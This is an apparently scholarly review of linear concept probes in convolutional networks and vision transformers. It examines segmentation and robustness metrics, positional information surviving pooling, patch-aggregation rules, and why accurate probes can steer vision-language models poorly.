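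Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that shared weights "consistently" improve this score, which they take as a sign that the network encodes concepts by channel. But the mask-trained probe's score fell from 0.231 to 0.225. The fall is about as large as the standard deviation between repeats, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

A uniform map, with the same positive value in every cell, gets a score equal to the fraction of the grid that the object covers. A score of 0.16 is far above this baseline for an object that fills 1% of the image, but below it for one that fills 30%. The researchers excluded objects that fill less than 1% but don't report the average size of the rest, so we can't tell how far the scores in the table are above the baseline. Reporting the uniform map's score for each concept would show this.

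Results from other methods give only a rough idea of which scores are normal. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) calculated the same ratio for three methods that locate Broden concepts in ResNet-50 without training on masks. Scores ranged from 0.179 to 0.233 for objects, about the same as for the probes in the table, but only from 0.060 to 0.069 for parts of objects. Parts usually cover less of the image, so they would tend to score lower even if the methods located them equally well.

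The score also depends on the method used to draw the map. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) tested networks that predict a class from a list of concepts. For the simplest of these networks, the average score on bird photographs was 0.280 with one method and 0.652 with another. A linear probe avoids some of this ambiguity because its map is an exact breakdown of the probe's own output, but spreading the bias over the grid can still distort the result.

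In the earlier example, the mask-trained probe gives a car cell 2 and the other 48 cells −1, before the bias adds 0.97 to each. Only the car cell is then positive, so the segmentation score is 1. If the background cells score −0.8 in another photograph, the bias raises them to 0.17 each, or about 8.2 in total, compared with 2.97 for the car cell. The segmentation score drops to 0.27, although the car stands out almost as clearly as before. The mask-trained probe's low accuracy suggests that its background scores often vary enough to have this effect, so its segmentation score may understate how well it outlines objects.

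However, the segmentation score favours mask-trained probes because they train on nearly the same task. A high score on new photographs shows that mask training generalises, but it is weaker evidence that the direction captures what makes something a car.

### Robustness and random directions

Flipping a photograph of a car horizontally leaves the car in the photograph, so a good "car" probe should give both versions a similar score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this with flips, Gaussian noise, greyscale versions and new backgrounds. If Δz_i is the difference between the activations of image i before and after the change, and v has length 1, robustness is

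R = 1 − (1/N) Σ_i |v · Δz_i| / ‖Δz_i‖

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine between the concept direction v and the change in activations. R is 1 if every change is perpendicular to v and 0 if every change is parallel to it.

| Training method | Flip | Noise | Greyscale | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 → 0.995 | 0.978 → 0.980 | 0.982 → 0.980 | 0.938 → 0.957 |
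| Difference of means | 0.983 → 0.993 | 0.963 → 0.964 | 0.975 → 0.967 | 0.908 → 0.913 |
| Mask-trained | 0.996 → 0.998 | 0.986 → 0.991 | 0.991 → 0.993 | 0.990 → 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.992 → 0.996 | 0.978 → 0.982 | 0.985 → 0.984 | 0.957 → 0.968 |
| Joint | 0.994 → 0.996 | 0.985 → 0.980 | 0.988 → 0.982 | 0.961 → 0.956 |

Shared weights made all five methods more robust to flips, but made four of them less robust to greyscale. The Joint direction also lost some robustness to noise and new backgrounds.

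Every score is above 0.9, but so is the score of a direction that represents nothing. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives how the cosine between random vectors in d dimensions varies. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d. When d is large, the cosine follows a nearly normal distribution, and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. A random direction therefore has a robustness of about

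R_random ≈ 1 − √(2/(πd))

For d = 100,352, this baseline is 0.9975, which is higher than any score in the table for a probe with separate weights. The ordinary probe's score of 0.938 for new backgrounds is worse than the baseline, even though it is close to 1. At that score, the cosine has an average size of 0.062, about 25 times as large as for a random direction.

A direction can have high robustness because it responds little to the change, even if it also responds little to the concept. Suppose one probe scores images with cars 10 points higher on average than images without them, and a new background shifts its scores by 1 point. For a second probe, the gap between the two groups is only 0.5 points and the shift is 0.2. If the activations change by the same amount in both cases, the second probe has the higher robustness, even though its shift is 40% of the gap, compared with 10% for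 the first probe. Dividing the shift by the gap would give a more useful measure. It might also change how the mask-trained probe compares with the others, since that probe has the highest robustness in the table but the lowest accuracy.

Sharing weights also changes the baseline. A flip mostly moves activations around the grid and changes the channel totals only slightly, so even a random direction with shared weights will be robust to flips. Turning a photograph grey can change a channel across the whole grid. If the change is the same at every position, only the 2,048 channel weights matter, and a random direction with shared weights has a robustness of about 0.982 instead of 0.9975. This may explain why shared weights help with flips but not with greyscale. The small losses in the greyscale column are therefore weak evidence that the directions got worse.

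### Overlap between concepts

The last measure, similarity, compares the directions for different concepts. With K concepts, it is the average cosine over all pairs:

similarity = (2 / (K(K − 1))) Σ_(j<k) v_j · v_k

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider high similarity between concept directions a likely sign of misalignment, because the directions then share features that can't be specific to each concept. Sharing weights lowered the similarity from 0.336 to 0.055 for the mask-trained probe, from 0.177 to 0.055 for Mixed and from 0.086 to 0.073 for the ordinary probe. But it raised the similarity from 0.206 to 0.362 for the difference of means and from 0.057 to 0.150 for Joint.

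The mask-trained probe with separate weights may have high similarity because most grid positions rarely contain the object. The weights at those positions mainly learn to predict that the object is absent, which they can do in much the same way for every concept.

An average near zero can hide strong overlaps, because positive and negative cosines cancel. For ordinary probes, "bush" and "river" had a cosine similarity of 0.45, while "sky" and "toilet" had −0.37. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this cancellation. Comparing individual pairs with chance would also help. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this by counting a cosine as above the baseline only if it exceeds 2/√d. That threshold is about 0.006 for directions with separate weights and 0.044 for those with shared weights.

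Zero isn't always the right target either, because a network may well represent related concepts, such as the animals "dog" and "horse", with some of the same features. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the directions of related concepts show the expected dependencies, which requires looking at the pairs instead of the average.

### More training images

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10, 25, 50, 100 and 250 training images on each side, using only concepts with at least 350 images. The ordinary and mask-trained probes classified images more accurately as the training set grew. The difference of means was accurate with few images but did not improve with more.

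This follows from the formula for the difference of means. Suppose a channel is 1 where there is a road and 0 elsewhere, and that roads appear in 90% of car photographs and 20% of the others. The channel's expected weight is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, however many photographs we use. More data makes the estimate more precise, but the direction being estimated still mixes car and road. A logistic probe can lower the road channel's weight once the training set includes enough cars without roads, or roads without cars, near the probe's decision boundary.

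More data also changed the images generated for the ordinary probes. Those for "dog" showed more eyes and snouts, and those for "car" showed fewer correlated features. The images for the difference of means hardly changed. The researchers therefore recommend the difference of means when concept images are scarce and the ordinary probe when they are plentiful.

As the training set grew, the difference of means and the Joint direction became less robust, and their directions for different concepts became more similar. The researchers suggest that these directions increasingly lie where activations are dense, so changes to an image interfere with more of them.

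### The "dog" direction and the network's output

Concept directions are often used to study a network's output, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. A step along the "dog" direction raised the output for dog breeds in about 70% of cases, regardless of which method had produced the direction. For most other classes the figure was close to 50%, as expected if the concept were irrelevant to them.

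With separate weights, the five methods gave similar patterns of scores, but some methods scored higher than others by a roughly constant amount. With shared weights, the methods gave nearly the same scores. The scores were also closer to 50% overall, and the peaks for related classes such as primates were smaller, especially for the ordinary and mask-trained probes. The researchers think that pooling confines the probes to a smaller space, where they are more likely to find similar directions.

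This makes the choice of training method less important for TCAV, but the shared result could still be wrong. All the probes were trained on photographs of dogs in their usual surroundings, so their directions could all partly represent those surroundings.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also departed from standard TCAV by using dog photographs for every class. Standard TCAV would use goldfish photographs for the class "goldfish". The difference is small for dog breeds, but for "goldfish" their score measures whether making a dog photograph more dog-like raises the goldfish output. The scores near 50% therefore don't show how the network would respond to "dog" in photographs of non-dog classes.

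The layer mattered more than the method in this test. Several late layers of ResNet-50 showed no clear peak for dog breeds, even though concepts generally become easier to separate with depth. Training on more images improved the scores only slightly. The researchers suspect that the directions in these layers are poorly aligned with the concept. Their main comparison covers only one layer of one network, so the gains from shared weights and masks may differ in other layers or networks.

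## Does pooling remove position from what the probe reads?

Pooling can leave information about position in the vector that the probe reads. A pooled probe gives the same score when the feature map shifts, whatever the network does. But the pooled vector is guaranteed to be free of position only if the network is also exactly equivariant, and real networks aren't.

### A left channel and a right channel

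Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to a ball in the left half of the photograph and one that responds to a ball in the right half. The channel totals are (1, 0) for a ball on the left and (0, 1) for a ball on the right, so a pooled probe with weights 1 and −1 distinguishes left from right perfectly. The probe is still invariant to shifts of the feature map, because moving an activation to another cell of the same channel doesn't change that channel's total. But moving the ball to the other half of the photograph moves the activation to the other channel, which changes both totals.

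Average pooling removes some traces of position. If a channel is more active in the top row by the same amount in every image, this adds the same constant to every total and gives no information about where the ball is. An object's position survives averaging only if the channel's response to the object depends on where the object is.

Max pooling can preserve information about position that sum pooling removes. Suppose a channel's background rises steadily from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and the ball adds 5 to the cell it is in. The total is the same wherever the ball is, but the maximum rises from 5 to 6 as the ball moves from left to right.

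### Naming the cell after pooling

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, to identify the cell. They gave the last convolutional layer one channel per cell and used each channel's average as the score for its cell. The network could therefore succeed only if a different channel responded to each cell.

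A second version shuffled the averaged channels at random before a final linear layer. The shuffle has to differ on each pass, because a linear layer could learn a fixed order.

| Grid | Guessing | Channels in order | Channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1% | 100% | 78.8% |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0% | 100% | 37.8% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 100% | 21.4% |

After shuffling, the linear layer can rely only on quantities that don't depend on order, mainly the total over all channels. A network can give each of nine cells a different total, but keeping 49 totals distinct is hard.

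Shuffling reduced accuracy less when the task was to name the object in the small photograph, from 82.6% to 73.6% on the 3 × 3 grid. Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends on the order of the channels and that object identity largely does not. The comparison is uneven because there were always ten kinds of object but up to 49 cells. With nine cells, the shuffled network was slightly better at naming the cell than the object. The unshuffled result matters more for probing because a probe has a fixed weight for each channel and so can always use their order.

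These networks were trained on location labels, so their perfect accuracy shows that location information can survive pooling, but not whether ordinary networks encode it in a form that does. To test this, Islam and colleagues' supplement reports an experiment on two frozen, trained versions of ResNet-18, one for classifying ImageNet photographs and one for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel). They trained only a 1 × 1 convolution, whose output was then averaged. Both steps are linear, so this readout is equivalent to a pooled linear probe with one output per cell. It recovered the location from both networks but, as before, failed when the channels were shuffled.

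An ordinary network's pooled vector can therefore contain information about position, at least when the image is a single small photograph on a black canvas. This is an easy case because nothing competes with the photograph, whereas a street scene has content in every cell.

### How borders mark a place

A filter has the same weights everywhere, but its response can still depend on position because of the image border. A three-pixel-wide filter centred on an edge pixel reaches one pixel beyond the image, and most networks fill that gap with zeros (zero padding).

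A filter with weights (0, 0, 1) copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, so it shifts a row of five pixels one step to the left. If the only bright pixel is in the middle, it stays within the row and pooling the output gives 1. If it is at the left end, it is shifted off the grid, the output is all zeros, and pooling gives 0. The pooled value therefore depends on where the pixel was.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network with one 5 × 5 filter and global max pooling can perfectly distinguish an image patch at the top left from the same patch at the bottom right. In deeper networks, the effect reaches further from the image edge because each layer can pass it on to the next. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this by placing small ImageNet photographs in opposite corners of a black square and adding increasingly wide black margins around it.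 Networks trained for the task could distinguish the two positions furthest from the edge, followed by frozen networks trained on ImageNet, then frozen networks with random weights. ResNet-18 still succeeded 128 pixels from the edge, and every pixel in a 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge.

Some filters respond to the padding itself, since a line of zeros next to ordinary activations looks like a sharp edge in the same place in every image. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) searched for these filters by comparing each filter's activations along the borders with its most extreme activations elsewhere. It found 81 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, or 2% of the filters examined. About three quarters of these respond to a single border, and some other filters respond especially strongly at corners.

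Later layers appear to use this signal. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the zeros with mirrored pixels for only those 81 filters, the average probabilities of most classes shifted, while the same change to 81 randomly chosen filters had little effect. Even among the 5,000 images whose outputs shifted most with mirrored pixels in the original 81 filters, the predicted class changed in only 67.

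Another kind of padding may not solve the problem. The border-detecting filters that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues examined closely stopped distinguishing the border under mirrored padding. But the networks of Islam and colleagues still reached 100% with mirrored padding and with repeated edge pixels. These networks were trained with that padding from the start, so they could presumably learn to recognise the mirrored or repeated pixels instead.

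Leaving out the padding makes networks rely even more on position. Kayhan and van Gemert trained small networks to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, with one order always near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. All the networks ended in global max pooling. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement and 8.4% when the two heights were swapped. Without padding, it was 100% and 0.2%. These networks had learned height instead of colour order, despite the pooling. Networks with padding that wraps around to the opposite edge scored 73.7% on both tests.

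### Invariance that comes from training

Strides, as well as borders, may make pooled features depend on position. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks on small objects that always appeared at the left of a black canvas, then tested them on the same objects elsewhere. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly at new positions, even though it averages each channel over the grid. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which is usually a sign of strides. VGG16, an older network, reached 98% accuracy once Biscione and Bowers added an averaging layer, so the same pooling step can work well in one architecture and badly in another.

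Networks that had first trained on ImageNet did better in new places in every case. Biscione and Bowers suggest that random cropping during that training was responsible, because it shows the network the same object in many positions. To measure invariance inside a network, they compared activations at the second-to-last layer:

I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

Here T is the average cosine similarity between activations for the same object in two places, and U is the average similarity between different objects in those places. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.6, then I is 0.75. The correction for U matters because some untrained networks give nearly the same activations for every image, which would make T high whatever the images show.

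The invariance score I was below 0.2 for almost all untrained networks. After training on objects placed all over the canvas, it averaged 0.83 on kinds of images that the network had never seen. But a high score doesn't prove that position is gone, because a linear readout may need only a small remaining difference to recover it.

### The bright corner in the "building" maps

A puzzling result from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues is consistent with this. For "building" and some other concepts, their attribution maps often light up in the upper corners of the photograph. They suspect that the probe checks the corners for sky, which would indicate an outdoor scene. But a probe that detects sky should highlight all of the sky, not just the corners.

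A flattened probe can create such a spot through its weights. It can give a sky channel a large weight in the upper corners, where a building is least likely to block the view, and hardly any weight elsewhere. A pooled probe has to give a channel the same weight in every cell. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pooled probes were much less prone to the corner pattern, which suggests that much of it came from position-specific weights. The pattern didn't disappear, however, so some channels' activations must also differ in the corners. The spatial norm can't reveal this, because it is equal at every position for a pooled probe.

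Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect padding, and Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, give a reason why it might affect the top and left most. For a layer with filter width k, stride s and p cells of padding on each side to use its padding evenly, an output n cells wide requires an input of width

s(n − 1) + k − 2p

With k = 3, s = 2, p = 1 and n = 112, this is 223. A standard input is 224 pixels wide, so the filters reach the zero padding only at the top and left. The same happens at each of the five steps where a ResNet shrinks its grid. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filters near these steps were lopsided. Training on 225-pixel images made them much more symmetric and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

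This would fit a bright upper-left corner better than a bright upper-right one. In the count by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 32 of the 81 filters respond only to the bottom border and 10 only to the top, so it doesn't point to the top in particular either. Padding remains a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require tracing the corner pattern to particular channels.

The corner may also matter less than it appears to on the map. If a border signal adds the same amount to the corner cell in every photograph, it brightens the map but doesn't affect which photographs the probe accepts. A real sky cue should add more, on average, in photographs with buildings than in those without, so comparing the two averages would be a quick test.

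### Checking a pooled probe

The easiest check is to run a blank image through the network and draw the probe's attribution map. In an exactly equivariant network, each channel would have the same value in every cell, and the map would be flat. Alsallakh and colleagues did this with a traffic-light detector and found lines along the borders that grew thicker in deeper layers. A bright corner in such a map can't come from image content such as sky, but a flat map is weaker evidence that position has been removed, because some filters may respond to the border only when there is image content next to it.

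Shifting a photograph can show whether position affects the score. The traffic-light detector gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when it lay in a certain band of the image, but a high score when the researchers moved the image up or down. For a concept probe, one can cut overlapping windows from a larger photograph, keeping the whole object in each, and measure the average change in score between them. Dividing this change by the difference in score between photographs with and without the concept shows how large the effect of position is. If that difference is 10 points and a shift changes the score by 0.5, position has a small effect.

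The size of the shift helps identify why the probe's score changes. In the last stage of ResNet-50, moving the image by 32 pixels moves the feature map by exactly one cell, so any change in the score comes from the borders or from new content at the edges. A 16-pixel shift is only half a cell, so the strides can also affect the score. Repeating the test with the object on a plain background removes the new content. Horizontal flips, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used to measure robustness, cannot replace shifts in this test because they do not change vertical position.

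A third option is to predict the object's coordinates from the pooled vector with a linear regression. Ordinary photographs are unsuitable because aeroplanes, for example, tend to be high in the frame, so a vector that only encodes "aeroplane" would predict position fairly well even in a perfectly equivariant network. It is better to paste each object in many places, choose the backgrounds independently of the place, and test on objects and backgrounds absent from the training data. If the regression succeeds but the probe's score barely changes under shifts, the pooled vector contains position but the concept direction is largely insensitive to it.

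If the score does change, a method from Islam and colleagues could help find the channels responsible. They ran street scenes and their mirror images through a segmentation network and ranked the pooled channels by how much each one changed between the two. Zeroing the top 500 of 2,048 channels lowered the network's mean IoU from 74.0% to 64.7%, while zeroing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Someone with a "building" probe could rank the channels using vertical shifts instead of mirror images, retrain the probe without the highest-ranked ones, and see whether the corner fades.

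### Position in patch tokens

Vision transformers receive position explicitly, and some keep it to the last layer. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's coordinates from its token. They used microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere, so a patch's content revealed little about its position. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

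The probes predicted position with an R² of 0.97 for DINOv3 and 0.76 to 0.86 for two sizes of DINOv2, both transformers trained on images without labels. R² was 0.07 for a transformer trained to classify ImageNet and 0.12 for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Each probe was trained on only about 2.5% of the patches, so a low value could mean that position takes more data to find. But *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes position probes trained on 50,000 images, and position still largely disappeared by the final layers of two image encoders.

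The type of position embedding doesn't explain the difference. DINOv3 had the highest R², even though its rotary encoding represents only the relative positions of patches in attention. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) reports slightly weaker results for rotary models, including DINOv3, but its probes predicted a token's exact row and column, which is harder than estimating its approximate position.

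In the DINO models, a few channels rise almost steadily across the image or outwards from its centre, whatever the image shows. Averaging such a channel over all tokens gives a constant, so a high R² for single tokens doesn't mean that the average reveals where an object is. A per-location probe, however, can use the channel directly. If a "sky" probe gives weight to a channel that is high near the top of every image, it can favour the upper half even though it applies the same weights at every location.

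Deleting the worst channels is not enough to remove the ramps. When Pawlowsky and colleagues set the four most position-dependent channels of the smaller DINOv2 to zero, R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) instead ran an image of pure noise through DINOv3, found the main directions in which its tokens varied, and removed those directions from the tokens of real images. This reduced false matches between patches at the same position in unrelated photographs. The method needs no training, so one could apply it before fitting a per-location probe, but it may also remove part of a concept like "sky" if the network encodes some of that concept along the same directions.

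## How should a probe combine the patches of a vision transformer?

Because self-attention mixes information between patches, the token for a patch of sky may also encode that there is a dog lower in the image. A probe for "dog" can therefore respond at patches that show no dog and miss some that do.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored the patches of a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The directions for "animal" and "person" both gave high scores around the dog, although there was no person in the picture. Many patches on the car had "car" scores no different from those of the background. Judging each patch separately would therefore detect a person who wasn't there and miss parts of the car. To decide whether the whole image contains a concept, a probe has to combine the patches.

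### Four formulas

Let z_1, …, z_N be the patch tokens of one layer and v a concept direction, so that patch t has the score s_t = v · z_t. Four common ways to get a single score for the image are

class token: S = v_CLS · z_CLS

mean: S = (1/N) Σ_t s_t

maximum: S = max_t s_t

attention: S = Σ_t α_t s_t, where α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_τ exp(s_τ)

The class token needs its own direction, v_CLS, because it represents information differently from the patch tokens. Taking the mean before or after applying the probe's weights gives the same score, but the order can change the score when taking the maximum. The formula applies the weights to each patch and then takes the highest score, whereas max pooling in a convolutional network usually takes each channel's maximum before the probe weights it.

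The attention formula comes from Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. Their version also adds a constant to every score inside the exponential, but this cancels out. The same vector v determines both how much weight a patch gets and what the probe reads from it. The length of v controls how selective the probe is, with S close to the mean patch score when v is very short and close to the maximum when v is very long. Suppose one of 256 patches scores 5 and the rest score 0. The strong patch then gets 37% of the weight, and S is 1.84. If training doubles the length of v, the patch scores 10 and gets 99% of the weight.

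Attention pooling can also lower an image's "car" score when a background patch becomes slightly more car-like, because that patch draws weight away from the strong patch. The rate at which S changes with the score s_t of patch t is α_t (1 + s_t − S). In the example with S = 1.84, this rate is negative for every patch that scores 0.

### A few strong patches

Goldberg and colleagues compared several of these rules, mainly on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open-weight model from Meta that takes images and text. They trained linear directions on individual patch tokens, then compared the scores of patches that show a concept with those of patches from images without it. They left out background patches from images with the concept because attention might have moved information about the concept into them.

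The scores of patches inside a concept overlapped heavily with those of patches from images without it. On OpenSurfaces, the part of Broden that labels materials such as wood and fabric, the separation grew with depth and then levelled off. Even where the separation was greatest, only about 40% of the patches inside a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the patches from images without it. A small number scored far higher, and Goldberg and colleagues call these SuperActivators.

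They measured detection by F1, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) and recall R (the share of images with the concept that the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For every concept and method, they chose the layer and threshold that worked best on validation images. The test scores below are for Llama on OpenSurfaces, Pascal (another part of Broden, with objects and their parts) and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes).

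| Image score | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Class token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| One random patch | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

The maximum did best on all three, and it also beat the answers the model gave when asked whether the concept was present. The advantage was smallest for materials, possibly because a wooden floor or a painted wall covers many patches, so averaging dilutes its signal less than that of a small object like a cup.

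The order of the other methods depends on the model. In CLIP, the class token scored 0.70 on COCO and 0.75 on Pascal, above the mean (0.68 and 0.70) but below the maximum (0.79 and 0.82). On CLEVR images with a single rendered object, CLIP's class token and the maximum both scored 0.99, while the mean scored 0.81. The class token seems to work better for images of one object than for crowded scenes.

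The comparison isn't entirely even. The patch directions were trained on outlines, which give many labelled patches per photograph, whereas a class-token direction gets only one example per photograph. The mean's score of 0.67 also comes from a direction trained on single patches, and a probe trained on averaged tokens might have done better. The table therefore shows how best to use a direction learned from patches, but is weaker evidence about which probe to train when only image-level labels are available.

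### How high should the threshold be?

Goldberg and colleagues next set the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of the patches inside the concept exceeded it. They still counted a concept as present if any patch exceeded the threshold. For most concepts in Llama, F1 peaked when this fraction was 5–10% and fell as they lowered the threshold to include more patches. Using 10% for every concept, rather than the best fraction for each, lowered F1 only slightly, to 0.80 on COCO, 0.55 on OpenSurfaces and 0.78 on Pascal.

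They conclude that the reliable evidence lies in a narrow tail and that the remaining patches add noise. But part of this result follows from taking the maximum. Suppose 2% of background patches exceed the threshold. If patches were independent, an image of 256 patches without the concept would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one patch above the threshold. To lower this false-alarm rate to 10%, only about 0.04% of background patches may exceed the threshold. Real patches resemble their neighbours, which makes the problem milder, but a rule that a single patch can trigger always needs a very high threshold.

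The same arithmetic also weakens their observation that most images with a concept have at least one patch above the 98th percentile of the background, because many images without the concept would have one too.

Patches with moderately high scores may therefore still be useful under a different rule, such as counting the patches above a lower threshold or averaging the top tenth of patch scores in each image. If neither rule improved on the maximum, that would strengthen the case that only the patches with extreme scores matter.

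### How attention can widen the gaps

Why would a few patches pull so far ahead? Goldberg and colleagues point to attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. A head computes how relevant every patch is to every other, and adds to each token a mixture of vectors from all the patches, weighted by relevance. The matrices W_Q and W_K determine relevance, and W_V and W_O determine what the head adds. The argument assumes that some heads use the concept direction v, scaled to length 1, for both purposes:

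W_Qᵀ W_K / √d = γ v vᵀ and W_O W_V = λ v vᵀ, with γ > 0 and λ > 0

Here d is the size of the head. Under these assumptions, two patches that both score high on the concept attend strongly to each other, and what they exchange is more of the concept. The score of patch i after the layer is

s_i′ = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j, where α_ij = exp(γ s_i s_j) / Σ_k exp(γ s_i s_k)

In an example with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, one of ten patches scores 2, one scores 1 and eight score 0. The patch that scores 2 gives much of its attention to itself, and its score rises to 2.97. The patch that scores 1 spreads its attention more widely and rises to 1.57. The patches that score 0 attend to all ten equally and rise to 0.30. The layer widens the gap between the top two scores from 1 to 1.39, and the gap between the bottom two from 1 to 1.27.

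In general, a gap Δ between two patches grows to (1 + λγV) Δ, where V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged over the range between the two patches. Gaps near the top grow faster than the others when the attention-weighted scores are skewed upwards, as they are when a concept is strong in only a few patches.

This advantage shrinks once the highest-scoring patch dominates the attention, because every strong patch then receives nearly the same addition. If two patches score 10 and 8 and both gain about 10, they end up at 20 and 18, and the weaker patch's score rises from 80% to 90% of the stronger one's. SuperActivators should therefore stand out most clearly before that point.

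A real layer contains other heads and further processing, which the proof treats as bounded noise. With this noise, the proof guarantees growth only for gaps that are large relative to the full range of scores. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the argument explains how attention amplifies an existing skew but not where the skew comes from.

They found at least one head of the assumed kind for every concept in every model, with a median of six. They then switched off heads at one depth of each model, starting with those most aligned with the concept, and measured the gap between the top 5% of patches and those in the middle of the distribution. For 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model (some of them text models), this shrank the gap more than switching off heads in random order. The experiment supports the claim that these heads widen the gap within a layer, but it doesn't show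 that the effect builds up over many layers into the tail that the detector uses.

### Locating a concept with its strongest patches

A concept direction is an average over many photographs, so it may match a particular dog only loosely. Goldberg and colleagues tried replacing it with the average of each image's own SuperActivator tokens. They then used standard attribution methods, some of which hide parts of the input, to find which patches contributed most to the similarity between the image's tokens and this average.

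For Llama's linear directions on COCO, the new target matched or improved the F1 between map and outline for all nine methods. With SHAP, which estimates each patch's average contribution, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.55. With LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding patches, it rose from 0.49 to 0.50 on COCO and from 0.60 to 0.68 on OpenSurfaces. All these tests used only images that contain the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so they exclude images where the detector found nothing.

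On COCO, however, none of these maps was as good as a plot of the patch scores s_t, which reached an F1 of 0.65. On Pascal the plain scores were worse than the best attribution map (0.59 against 0.72), and on OpenSurfaces they were much worse (0.31 against 0.68). The image-specific target made plain similarity maps worse on all three collections, and on COCO their F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.50. An average of a few tokens from a dog's head contains the lighting and texture of that head along with "dog", which may be why it matches the rest of the dog poorly. Since the plain scores need no extra computation, it makes sense to check them against a few outlines before trying a more elaborate method.

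### Accurate probes that steer badly

In a steering experiment, researchers move a model's activations along a concept direction and check whether its answers change accordingly. Savietto and colleagues did this with three open-weight models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They steered the image tokens at the point where these enter the language model.

Their concepts were 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square", in synthetic scenes with up to about 40 objects. To turn concept A into concept B, they changed every token:

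z_t′ = z_t − (z_t · v_A) v_A + (z_t · v_A) v_B

This removes the part of the token that lies along A and puts the same amount along B. A trial succeeded only if the model then reported B, no longer reported A, and still reported a third object that the change should not have affected.

They trained one set of probes with attention pooling and another with mean pooling, using the same kind of scenes and the same procedure. For a third set of directions, they took the average token for each concept from images of a single shape in many positions and subtracted the overall average token. The first number in each cell is the probe's accuracy on new scenes (50% is chance), and the second is the share of successful steering trials.

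| Direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-pooled probe | 99.9% / 0.0% | 98.0% / 2.0% | 98.7% / 0.0% |
| Mean-pooled probe | 88.3% / 53.5% | 73.2% / 2.9% | 88.8% / 10.4% |
| Difference of averages | – / 78.1% | – / 35.9% | – / 75.3% |

The attention-pooled probes detected the concepts almost perfectly but were nearly useless for steering. The mean-pooled probes steered better, though they were clearly less accurate. Their lower accuracy is expected, since a single shape among dozens contributes little to the average. The improvement in steering was large only in Qwen, and in InternVL it was less than one percentage point.

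Savietto and colleagues also tried to repair the attention-pooled directions. If colour and shape vary independently, the 36 combinations should need only ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape. They therefore used principal component analysis to keep only the ten main dimensions of the 36 probe directions. Steering success rose to 44.2% in Qwen, 46.8% in InternVL and 17.9% in Gemma. In InternVL, repaired attention pooling did better than every other method, including mean pooling. Mean-pooled probes, repaired or not, did not steer best in any model.

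Savietto and colleagues suspect that accurate directions can steer badly because the probes find shortcuts that separate the training scenes but that the model doesn't use. One such shortcut may be the kind of distractor that Pahde and colleagues measured, an unrelated feature that the probe uses to cancel noise. Suppose a red square adds (1, 0) to a token, while the lighting adds (t, t), where t varies between −5 and 5. The direction (1, −1) cancels the lighting, so its score is always 1 with the square and 0 without it. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second feature, which has nothing to do with red squares. The difference of averages is (1, 0), because the lighting averages out. Adding (1, 0) is the right way to change the token, but this direction detects the square poorly because the lighting can change the score by much more than the 1 point that the square adds.

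The type of pooling may also affect steering. The steering formula changes every token in proportion to its score for A, so stray scores on background patches put stray amounts of B there. Training an attention-pooled probe hardly constrains the exact scores of low-scoring patches, because the probe gives them almost no weight, whereas a mean-pooled probe weights every patch equally.

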